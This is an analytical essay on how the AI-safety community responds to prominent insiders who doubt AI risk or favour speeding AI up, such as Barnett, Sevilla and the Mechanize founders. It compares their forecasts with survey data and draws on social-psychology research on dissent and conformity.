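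Grilo added that a large prize is less tempting than it looks if it is unlikely. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's spending adds about the same amount to their welfare. A hundredfold rise in income is about 6.6 doublings, so a 1% chance of it is worth only 0.066 of a doubling. The chance would have to exceed about 15% for the gamble to be better than a certain doubling. In January 2026 Mechanize's prospects were uncertain. The deal with Google that the press reported in August would make the incentive much stronger, although even $1.5 billion split three ways would leave each founder well short of a billion.

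Yudkowsky and Barnett each joined the thread once, and both wrote about money. Some users had said that a donor requested Yudkowsky's high salary so that he could afford to change his mind. Yudkowsky explained that the donor had instead made a separate, one-time gift of cryptocurrency, which did not come through MIRI and was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely. He also said that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter that building AI as fast as possible might be dangerous, and in the early 2020s he declared that technical work on alignment would not finish in time. He did not lose his job either time. But in both cases he had become more worried about AI, and Bouchard had asked what would happen if he became much less worried.

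Barnett thought the charge that Yudkowsky was motivated by money was very weak, and guessed that Yudkowsky could earn as much in work unrelated to AI risk. He called the same charge against himself more plausible, because he had far more to gain, but said it did not match his experience. He said he had been arguing against the case for AI risk in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, and as far as he remembered had no plan to start an AI company until very shortly before Mechanize. He added that if money were his concern, he could have kept quiet, or started a company that did the same work but called itself a safety company.

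Barnett's best evidence is that he held his opinion before he had a financial interest in it, so the interest cannot explain why he formed it. It could still explain why he has kept the opinion, or become surer of it, as new evidence has arrived. One commenter argued that the rest of his defence shows he is not lying, but that people who reason in their own interest usually deceive themselves first, and will give up some profit to keep thinking well of themselves.

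Barnett believes that people's friends and colleagues influence their views far more than money does. He notes that many billionaires support higher taxes on themselves, which costs them little because one person's support hardly ever changes the law. If he is right, critics have focused on the wrong incentive. But his argument also applies to him, because he now works among people who have staked their careers on automation, and to forum members whose friends are mostly afraid of it.

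None of this helps much in judging the essay, which relies on public facts about evolution, neural networks and chatbots. Laing's strongest comparison was with tobacco companies, but the public had good reason to distrust those companies because they had concealed evidence. A forum member had suggested a similar standard during the row over Mechanize's launch, saying that "sellout" would fit somebody at Epoch who concealed data. Nobody in the thread accused the founders of that. The founders' stake in the conclusion is a good reason to check, as S.K. did, whether they left out inconvenient cases.

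Bouchard complained on 4 February that only one comment so far had dealt with the substance. There was indeed only one such discussion by then, started by Tristan Katz, who argued that an AI's goals need not be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human would be dangerous too. A detailed objection to the comparison between evolution and training appeared on 20 April and scored 3. Grilo responded by offering its author a bet on whether AI would transform the world by about 2035, and they were still discussing terms in May. Grilo put the chance that he would never be repaid, for reasons unrelated to AI, at around 25%, and the chance of human extinction this century at well under 1%.

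### Why the replies differed

Tone may explain why some critics questioned the dissenters' motives. Hanson and Yudkowsky had shared a blog, and in 2023 Barnett warned that his summary of MIRI's position might be an unfair caricature and offered to correct it. The 2025 essay, by contrast, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. One forum member found the founders' writing full of animosity. Bouchard blamed the other side, because Yudkowsky had recently said that people who expect AGI to take more than 30 years are like potted plants. Contempt on either side encourages readers to discuss the people involved. However, critics also questioned the motives of Sevilla, who was polite.

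| Dissent | Usual reply | Manner | Was there a fortune to be made from AI? | Was the author speeding AI up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008–2013 | Substance | Friendly | Hardly | No |
| Barnett, 2023–2024 | Substance | Careful | Yes | No |
| Sevilla, 2025 | Motives | Mild and personal | Yes | No, but one critic thought so |
| Mechanize essay, 2025–2026 | Motives on the EA Forum, substance on LessWrong | Scornful | Yes | Yes |

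The growth of the AI industry must account for some of the difference. In 2008 nobody could accuse Hanson of denying a sudden takeoff for money, because nobody would have paid him for that opinion. The industry's growth has also made mistakes seem more urgent. One forum member thought that effective altruism's social norms had hardened, and that ten years earlier someone who cared only about people born within the next century could have run a university group without anyone objecting. Another replied that members had reasonably changed their priorities as experts came to expect powerful AI sooner. But the industry was already booming when Barnett got careful answers from MIRI, so its growth does not fully explain the difference.

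The cases better fit the explanation that critics turned to motives when a dissenter moved from opinion to action. Barnett held much the same views in 2024 and 2026, but readers who had discussed those views when he was a researcher discussed his finances once he was a founder. The first accusation against Sevilla also came from somebody who thought he had joined Mechanize. The argument about him continued after he corrected the mistake, perhaps because he directed an organisation whose choices affected other people. It may also have continued because he had said what he cared about, which is hard to discuss without discussing him, while Hanson and Barnett had offered forecasts and readings of old texts.

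Four cases cannot separate these explanations, because several things changed at once. Barnett became a founder, adopted a harsher tone and acquired a financial interest within about two years. Separating the explanations would require a scornful essay by someone with nothing to gain, or a courteous one by a founder, and a comparison of the replies on the same forum. Responses also varied by forum. The 2025 essay received its most thorough answer on LessWrong and its longest argument about money on the EA Forum, so someone who read only one forum would misjudge how the community responded.

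All four cases also drew attention. Hanson helped start the discussion, Sevilla runs a well-known institute, and Barnett had posted for years before he became notorious. Critics might have ignored a newcomer who made the same arguments, in which case the newcomer would not appear in this comparison.

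## How wide a range of views the dissenters cover

The dissenters disagree with the community on at least five separate questions: when AI will do most human work, how abruptly that will happen, how likely a catastrophe is, whether faster development is good, and what governments should do. How widely the dissenters' own views range depends on the question.

A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, gave a date for AGI and a probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that differences in their dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

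### Where seven people stand

The table compares the five dissenters with Yudkowsky and with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, two of the best-known people on the other side. A dash means there is no dated statement clear enough to compare.

| | When AI does most work | How abruptly | Chance of catastrophe | Is faster better? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Probably within a century (2008) | Under 1% for a local takeoff (2008) | No figure, but extermination unlikely (2008) | – | Too early for much work on AI risk (2019) |
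| Erdil | All remote work around 2045 (2025) | Software explosion unlikely (2025) | No figure, but evidence for doom very weak (2025) | Yes (2025) | – |
| Besiroglu | All remote work around 2040 (2025) | "Intelligence explosion" not a useful concept (2025) | As Erdil (2025) | Yes (2025) | – |
| Barnett | Growth above 5% a year by 2035–2040 (2025) | Software explosion unlikely (2025) | As Erdil (2025) | Yes (2025) | Less regulation than most effective altruists want (2024) |
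| Sevilla | Almost full automation by 2045 (2025) | – | 15% that AI is net bad for humans (2025) | Yes, on balance (2025) | No export controls, many developers (2025) |
| Yudkowsky | Probably within a century (2008) | Over 10% for a local takeoff, by Hanson's estimate (2008) | Nearly certain with present methods (2025) | No (2025) | Nobody should build superintelligence (2025) |
| Kokotajlo | Coding automated by mid-2028 (2026) | Eight months from superhuman coder to AI far better than the best human AI researchers (2025) | 70% (2024) | No (2026) | Delay superintelligence to 2040 (2026) |

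Kokotajlo told The New York Times that there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Sevilla's 15% estimate also includes milder outcomes, so the two men disagree by more than the difference between their figures.

Kokotajlo's and Barnett's dates are for different events. Kokotajlo's is for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People could still be doing most other work then. Barnett's is for the US or world economy growing by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, which depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

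One person's dates for the same thing can vary a lot. In April 2025 Erdil told Patel, the podcaster who had invested in Mechanize, that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045. Besiroglu suggested taking about five years, or 20%, off Erdil's forecast. But in a conversation that Epoch had published three weeks earlier, Erdil said that AI able to do any remote job was maybe 30 years away, which would be about 2055. Erdil's own two forecasts differ by ten years, so the five-year gap between him and Besiroglu does not mean much.

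In that earlier conversation, Erdil and Barnett measured their disagreement in ratios. Erdil expected to wait about 35 years for 5% growth and Barnett 10 to 15, so Erdil's wait was about three times as long. Barnett thought his timeline differed from that of Dario Amodei of Anthropic by about the same ratio. Erdil recalled that when he debated timelines with Kokotajlo in November 2023, theirs differed by a factor of about ten.

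Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts may not have moved much closer together since. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder was about two years away, and Erdil's date of 2045 was about 19 years away. Erdil had shortened his timelines, mainly because the leading AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected, but Kokotajlo's date was also getting closer.

Besiroglu expected a long wait because AI had gained a major new ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, only about once every three years. Each came with roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought that compute could grow another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it took up a sizable share of world output. At the old rate, that would be enough for only one more such ability, and he thought AI might need several, including the ability to stay on course through very long tasks.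 The weakness in this reasoning is that nobody knows how to count abilities. Patel suggested that today's models might already have the hard part, and that the rest might be comparatively easy to add.

A single date also leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Every date the dissenters have given for automation falls within that range.

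The table gives no recent date for Hanson. Erdil said that Hanson likes to extrapolate from the share of the economy that AI has automated so far, which would put full automation centuries away. Erdil rejects that method, so he may disagree with Hanson about timing as much as he does with Kokotajlo.

### How their views compare with those of larger groups

The people surveyed before the summit gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. Respondents disagreed far more about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 25%, the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

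Sevilla's date of 2045 is therefore at the very edge of this group's range on timing, although his 15% would not stand out as an estimate of risk. The risk comparison is rough because the survey question covered only permanent catastrophe, from any cause.

The survey also covered people who had chosen to work on existential risk and had been invited by the organisers. One critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another reader pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders, so the survey would tend to understate how common their view is.

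Epoch AI describes a more junior group of forecasters who gave similar answers. Most had some experience of AI, but usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, above 10%.

The definition of AGI can change the dates people give by years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. Someone who agrees with Erdil and Barnett that AI will automate ordinary work before research should give a later date under this definition than under the summit's, and someone who expects research to be automated first should give an earlier one.

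In 2026 the community's forecasts moved away from the dissenters' 2025 positions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August the project wrote that its timelines had shortened slightly again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, nearly double its author's earlier estimate.

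FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters who have published at least two dated predictions. Everyone on its list who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Between 2023 and 2025, Besiroglu was one of the few who moved theirs later. The founders may well have shortened their timelines since 2025 too, in which case the table overstates the present gap.

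Forecasts from outside the community put AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

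The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. To reach an even chance overall, the conditional forecast has to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point lies halfway between the median and the upper quartile, or around 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's forecast, so it is only approximate.)

Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch, but even his later date for remote work is slightly earlier than this, and the date he gave Patel is more than ten years earlier. He sounds sceptical among AI safety researchers but would be somewhat bullish on this panel.

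The panel's forecasts may be too slow, though. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. These figures cover only software, and AI could master programming much sooner than everything else, as Erdil expects. Still, the panel's 2050 forecast is better evidence of what a broad group of experts believes than of when AGI will arrive.

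### What changes if the dissenters are struck out

It is useful to ask who else would still hold each view if the five dissenters were removed from the table. Looking only at who would be left in the table is less useful, because we can learn little about the community from the two worried men who would remain.

Adding the dissenters' dates to those given at the summit changes little. At least one person there gave 2045, as Sevilla and Erdil had. The summit answers were anonymous, so some of the four dissenters who have given recent dates may already be counted. If none are, adding all four would shift the median by two places in a ranked list of 63. Some people on the EA Forum give much later dates. In January 2026, a commenter on the post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000.

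People who expect AGI to take a long time now have to defend that view. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives four reasons why long timelines are "still possible". Without Epoch's researchers, fewer people would be using detailed models to argue for long timelines.

Removing the dissenters would have narrowed the range of views on how abruptly AI will advance more in 2008 than in 2026. Without Hanson, the 2008 debate would have lost its main opponent of a local takeoff. By 2026, belief in a slower takeoff no longer depended on him or on Epoch, since Paul Christiano and others inside AI safety had argued for it too. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, one of the community's most widely read writers, gives an even chance that it will take less than four years to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that is clearly smarter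 than the greatest human geniuses in most fields, and a 25% chance that it will take more than ten. Without the dissenters, the claim that ordinary work will be automated before research would mostly disappear. Alexander, by contrast, expects superhuman AI to arrive before businesses have finished adopting human-level AI.

Without these five people, low estimates of risk would lose their best-known defenders, but the overall range of estimates would change little. A quarter of the junior forecasters gave no more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and Vasco Grilo, who shared the founders' essay on the EA Forum, puts the chance of human extinction this century at well under 1%. In an earlier tournament of superforecasters and specialists, individual estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the top and bottom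 5% of answers and the few people who answered zero.

Acceleration is the exception, because four of the five dissenters think faster AI development is good on balance, and very few other people in the community say so publicly. Bostrom comes closest, since he often recommends developing AGI quickly, but he would then pause before deploying it widely. Without the four, the community would mostly be arguing about how much to slow down and how. This conclusion is based on public statements, however. The summit survey covered where money should go, not whether AI should come faster, so it cannot show how many people privately agree with Barnett.

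Policy is harder to judge because the dissenters have said less about it. Leaving Sevilla out would lose his opposition to export controls, but not his main worry, that people will use AI to seize power. In the summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing this, the strongest agreement on any risk. On average they wanted slightly fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though this result came almost entirely from people who expect AGI after 2032. Sevilla had ranked the dangers in much the same order ten months earlier. One critic complained that prominent attendees had promoted work on preventing human power seizures in memos on the reading list. The organiser replied that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

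### The case for calling the range narrow

On this view, the dissenters and their critics disagree but share many basic assumptions. All of them expect AI to transform the world, probably within the lifetimes of many people now alive. They use growth models and probabilities in their arguments, and they judge actions by their expected consequences. Barnett and his opponents even use the same calculation to weigh the lives that delay would save against those it would lose, but with different inputs. Most economists would find Hanson's forecast of economic output doubling in weeks at least as strange as anything Yudkowsky has predicted.

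They also learned these habits on the same blogs and forums, so they may share mistakes. For example, if economic growth at ten times today's rate is impossible for a reason neither side has considered, both sides will be wrong.

Some of this resemblance follows from the definition of an inside dissenter. The dissenters' agreement that AI will be transformative is more informative, because the definition does not require it.

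### The case for calling it wide

Two people can agree on nearly everything and still want opposite AI policies. Under the simplest assumptions in the earlier calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Suppose one person thinks it would cut the risk by 1 point and another thinks 0.5. The first should campaign to slow AI down and the second should consider joining Mechanize, even though a survey would barely detect the difference between their views.

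Whether to speed AI up is also the disagreement that most affects what people do. Expecting advanced AI in 2033 instead of 2045 changes how urgently someone works on safety, but someone who changes their mind about acceleration may start trying to undo their former colleagues' work. A few able people speeding AI up could do real harm if the community is right about the danger. If the founders are right, the rest of the community is causing deaths by delaying AI.

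Some of the differences are about more than small numbers, and adjusting a growth model would not resolve them. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares write, in a passage from their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however developers train it. The founders think this claim has almost no evidence behind it.

Both cases are right about different things, because the dissenters make a wide range of recommendations from similar assumptions and methods. A group can learn a lot from them about whether it has misjudged the benefits of delay, but much less about whether it has misjudged what kind of technology AI is, because they mostly agree with it on that.

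### A position none of them holds

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. They do not find superintelligence a useful guide to policy. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organizations, which they think would make society more fragile.

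Erdil comes closest to this among the dissenters. He told Patel that people underestimate how complicated jobs are, and that a travel agent spends little of the day booking flights and hotels. Narayanan and Kapoor could say the same. But Erdil thinks AI will eventually do all of the travel agent's job, and everyone else's, and that the economy will then grow explosively. Hanson also expects explosive growth, and Sevilla expects almost full automation. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption will help keep AI normal, while Erdil thinks it mainly determines when AI will stop being normal.

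Many experts take the normal-technology view seriously, at least for the next 15 years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 35% to the two levels above it and 30% to everything below. They therefore gave about a two-thirds chance that AI would matter no more than electricity. Their average forecast had risen slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06.

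These figures do not separate Erdil from Narayanan and Kapoor very clearly, because someone who expects full automation of remote work in 2045 could also put AI at level 8 in 2040. Their views diverge after that. A community that added only Erdil would therefore have someone who agrees with the sceptics about the next decade but with the believers about the eventual outcome.

None of the prominent dissenters holds the normal-technology view, perhaps because a person who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has little reason to spend years on forums devoted to its dangers. The view is not entirely absent from the community, since the forum commenter who put the chance of AGI by 2035 at less than 1 in 10,000 is at least close to it on timing.

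### Who can act on their views

Everyone gets one answer in a survey, but people differ greatly in what they can do about their opinions. The anonymous sceptic on the forum can write comments and collect votes. Hanson had a tenured job outside the community, so he could disagree without risking his income. He also had standing within the community, since MIRI published his side of the debate. But no organisation was carrying out his ideas about AI.

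Sevilla holds the most powerful post of any dissenter still inside the community. Epoch is neutral on whether advancing AI is good, so his post there lets him influence what people know about AI but gives him no budget to speed it up.

Mechanize's founders, by contrast, have a company, a staff and investors who nearly all come from the technology industry, so they do not need the community's approval to carry on. If Google completes the deal it was discussing in August 2026, they will have far more money than most AI safety organisations. But they have lost much of the trust that would get them invited to meetings where safety funders and researchers make plans.

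People who want to slow AI down have organisations inside the community to work for. The AI Futures Project, for example, produced a plan for delaying superintelligence and proposals for domestic regulation in 2026, as well as its forecasts. Respondents to the summit survey wanted much more money for advocacy and policy work. Their median risk estimate was 25%, so they probably did not mean advocacy for faster AI.

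Even critics who thought the summit too narrow did not ask for more accelerationists. One of them named five camps outside the mainstream that also claim to care about existential risk: people around MIRI, the PauseAI campaign, academic machine learning researchers, people who study social and political dangers, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these had decent representation. The critic described the Anthropic camp as more positive about racing to build AI, but none of the five camps consisted of people who think AI is probably safe and should come sooner. He proposed judging such a meeting by whether the organisers invite the strongest critics of the consensus from each camp, a test they could fully meet without inviting Barnett.

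## Whether inside dissenters change what a group believes

A group can tolerate a dissenter, answer them, or change its mind because of them. The first two are easy to observe. MIRI did both with Hanson when it published his half of the 2008 debate next to Yudkowsky's. Showing that he also changed minds at MIRI would require evidence that someone there came to believe something different because of him. People seldom record that their beliefs changed or why, and the cause is hard to isolate because people reading a dissenter are also watching new AI systems come out and talking to colleagues.

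Psychologists can avoid this problem by planting a dissenter in some groups but not in others and comparing what everyone else does.

### What one ally does to a majority

The best-known of these experiments show how hard it is to dissent at all. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked groups of male students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer aloud. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students he tested against a unanimous group gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

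Asch then gave the student an ally who answered correctly, and errors fell to a quarter of their previous level, or roughly 9%. Errors also fell to 9% when the other dissenter instead chose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's. So a dissenter who is badly wrong can still make it easier for others to say what they see.

The ally's help did not last if the ally changed sides. During the first six trials, when they had an ally, 18 of 27 students stayed completely independent. Once the ally joined the majority, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had one. Errors rose less if the ally left the room for an appointment.

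Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's basic experiment with 210 people on a Swiss campus and found an error rate of 33%. Paying one franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25%. They also tested political opinions. When the rest of the group wanted trade unions to have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group was against it. Over five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The study confirms the effect of group pressure, but it did not test whether an ally reduces that effect. A review they cite found an average error rate of 25% in 44 close replications. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* reports that a British replication from 1980 found almost no conformity.

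If the ally effect carries over to forums, a dissenter may mainly influence people who already have doubts. A possible example comes from the argument about Mechanize, in which one EA Forum member quoted Sevilla's remark that he had become more sceptical of AI risk and added that the same seemed to be happening to them. Sevilla may have made this change easier to admit, though he did not necessarily cause it.

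### A minority that does not waver

In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) reversed Asch's arrangement by putting the people who had been told what to answer in the minority. They showed 36 blue slides to groups of six, each with four real participants and two people following instructions. When these two called every slide green, the real participants said "green" in 8.42% of their answers. When the two called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the figure was 1.25%.

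The consistent pair had a large effect on about a third of the majority and no visible effect on the rest. The 8.42% rate works out to about three of the 36 slides called green per participant. But Macmillan's *7.4 Minority Influence*, a section of a psychology textbook, reports that only 32% of participants ever called a slide green, so those people must have averaged about nine slides each.

Moscovici thought that people go along with majorities without much thought. He thought they consider a minority's position more carefully because it is unusual, and may come to accept it in private. Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, add that a minority's public influence tends to be weak or even negative. Its effects appear later, in private, or on a related question that the minority never mentioned.

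Later findings have been less favorable to the theory. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, reviews six decades of research and concludes that minorities sometimes prevail, but only in a narrow range of circumstances, and usually by making the majority doubt its position. She also criticizes most studies for looking at a single encounter and measuring changes in individual attitudes, although Moscovici had set out to explain how societies change.

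Prislin also mentions that majorities that adopt an idea often forget who started it, which makes influence hard to trace. If the community rarely credits Hanson, it may have forgotten his role, or he may never have had much influence. If influence can be private, delayed and forgotten, almost any record is consistent with it, so dissenters cannot claim credit just because opinion later moved their way.

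The number of dissenters may matter too. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* describes an online experiment in which committed minorities converted between 72% and 100% of their groups once they made up about a quarter of the members. Five dissenters in a community of thousands are far below that share. But the experiment tested conventions, which people benefit from sharing, whereas a forecaster gains nothing from predicting the same wrong date as others, except perhaps their approval.

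### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

In two experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a group can get the benefits of dissent by asking a member to argue the other side. She recounts the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, people who all favoured a low sum discussed by computer, in groups of four, how much compensation an injured person should receive. The messages they saw were written in advance so that Nemeth could control every argument. In some groups, one member appeared to sincerely want a much higher sum. In others, a member made the same case after the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate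 thought of more reasons to support their original view.

The second experiment used a management problem and a stricter comparison. In one condition, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. Participants still came up with fewer and less creative solutions than those who read the same arguments from a sincere dissenter who hadn't been assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that we treat people differently when we know they are acting, partly because we can't hope to persuade them.

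Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested them, and her account gives no sample sizes. Producing more solutions also doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions. Still, the result bears on "steelmanning", a common rationalist habit of stating the strongest version of a view they reject, which the community is proud of. In the row over Mechanize, one forum member used the word to introduce the best case for the founders' critics. Steelmanning may help people understand an argument, but Nemeth's evidence suggests it's a poor substitute for someone like Barnett, who believes the argument and will keep defending it in the comments.

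### Harsher on insiders, and kinder to them

Two well-known findings about insiders appear to conflict. José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens (1988) asked Belgian students to judge likeable and unlikeable Belgians and North Africans. The students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans, a pattern psychologists call the black sheep effect. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2002) had Australians read criticism of Australians. Readers took it better, and agreed with it more, when the critic was also Australian.

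The Belgian students were judging a person, while the Australians were mostly deciding what to make of a criticism. A member who behaves badly can make the whole group look bad, which a stranger does not, so other members have more reason to condemn that person. But a member who criticises the group probably knows it well and wants it to do better, which makes the criticism easier to accept. People can condemn the same dissenter or accept their criticism, depending on whether they still believe the dissenter cares about the group.

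This fits Barnett's experience quite well. MIRI's researchers argued with him in 2023 about what they had once said, and three years later, when he had a company, forum members argued about his money. One commenter on the launch of Mechanize wrote that the community should stay open to criticism of its assumptions but still condemn people who hold contrarian views with unreasonable confidence and do damage by acting on them. This position is coherent, but it leaves the majority to decide when confidence is unreasonable.

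According to the Macmillan textbook, a minority is also more persuasive when it is consistent but willing to compromise, and when the majority sees it as part of the same group. Mechanize's founders were consistent, but they gave up most of the other advantages when they compared Yudkowsky's method to theology and started a company that many community members think is dangerous.

### When slow agreement helps

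The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this question mathematically in papers from 2007 and 2010. In his models, researchers choose repeatedly between two methods. They know how well the old one works, but have to try the new one to find out whether it is better. Each researcher uses whichever method looks better, then revises their beliefs based on their own results and those of their contacts. If everybody gives up on the new method, nobody produces any more evidence about it, so the group can never discover that it was better.

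As a simplified example of the danger, suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. Four doctors each try the new one on ten patients and will drop it if it cures fewer than half.

| | Chance of dropping the better treatment |
|---|---|
| One doctor, judging by ten patients | 17% |
| All four doctors, after pooling all 40 results | 7% |
| All four doctors, each judging only by their own ten patients | 0.08% |

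Doctors who pool their results are each less likely to be wrong, but when one is wrong, they all are. If the doctors judge separately, at least one will almost certainly continue with the new treatment, and the results can later persuade the others. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections agreed more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better method. Stubborn researchers could protect a group in a similar way, but groups that were both sparsely connected and very stubborn took too long to learn anything.

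Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) later found that the benefit of fewer connections appears mainly when the problem is hard, such as when the two methods are nearly equally good or there is little data. Forecasting AI takeoff fits that description fairly well. The model therefore suggests that the community benefits if a few people keep working out the consequences of long timelines after most others have moved on.

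The model applies much less well to acceleration. Zollman's doctors can try the new treatment on a few patients and stop, but nobody can try a rapid AI takeoff on a small part of the world. If the community is right about the danger, the whole group would be harmed by the experiment. So the model supports keeping a minority opinion alive, but gives little reason to welcome everything the minority does.

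### How far a laboratory resembles a forum

The pressure to conform should be weaker on a forum than it was in Asch's experiments. The students in those experiments were alone against a group they could see, and they had to answer aloud within seconds. Forum members can wait a week, check the evidence, use a pseudonym, or say nothing. Many of them also enjoy disagreement, and rationalist culture rewards people for admitting they were wrong.

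Other differences strengthen the pressure to conform. Asch's students could forget the others once the experiment ended, whereas members of the community may depend on each other for jobs, grants and friends. Franzen and Mader, whose participants were also strangers, say that nobody yet knows whether the pressure is greater among people who know each other. Forums also display a score next to each comment, so readers see what the majority thinks before they make up their minds.

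According to the textbook, minorities also have more influence on opinions than on facts. In one study, they had more influence when Italian students were asked where Italy *should* buy its oil than when the students were asked where it *did*. AI forecasts are about facts, but nobody can yet check when AI will automate most work the way they can check which line is longest, so people may treat these forecasts more like opinions.

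In *The Limits of Conformity*, Franzen and Wöhner tested 201 members of the general public in Bern and found nearly as much conformity as among students. People conformed less when the statements were more extreme, and more when the rest of the group was well dressed and had prestigious jobs. Both findings could apply to a community where the majority's position concerns human extinction and some of its supporters are famous. The first effect would reduce conformity and the second would increase it, but the study doesn't show which would be stronger.

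The experiments therefore give a few reasons to expect dissenters to matter, but no estimate of how much. They also begin after the groups have formed. On a forum, people who find the majority's views absurd can leave, so the readers who remain may be unusually hard or easy to persuade.

### How slow takeoff spread

Slow takeoff is the best candidate for an idea that the community got from an inside dissenter. Hanson was its main defender in the 2008 debate. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *Takeoff speeds*, which within a few years was probably the standard statement of the view.

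Christiano gave slow takeoff a testable definition, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Growth of about 19% a year would therefore come before growth of 100%. One of his main reasons for expecting a slow takeoff was that somebody would build an AI that was mediocre at improving AI before anybody built one that was excellent at it, and companies would use the mediocre one. Extremely powerful AI would then arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI had already transformed.

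Hanson could plausibly have influenced Christiano through Katja Grace, who had written for Hanson's blog before she started AI Impacts, which studies how often technologies have made sudden jumps. Christiano helped her in its early days. But he would have known the 2008 debate anyway, and these connections are not evidence that Hanson influenced him.

The two arguments are also less alike than they seem. Hanson mainly denied that one project would pull far ahead of the others, while Christiano's definition is about how quickly the whole economy speeds up. Hanson's growth forecast might count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. If a new sector doubled every two weeks and simply added its output to an old economy growing 3% a year, the new sector would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. A year before it caught up with the old economy, it would be too small to notice, and over the four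 years before that, world output would rise by only 13%. Output would then double within a single year without having first doubled over four, even if no single project were in charge. A more gradual change, like the one Hanson fitted to the arrival of industry, could count as a slow takeoff.

Christiano reached a conclusion related to Hanson's, but he based his arguments on how people develop AI and left out brain emulation and the idea of AIs as our descendants. He was also trying to make AI safe, and he did not use slow takeoff as a reason to stop worrying. That probably made the view easier for other safety researchers to accept, since people are more readily persuaded by someone they identify with.

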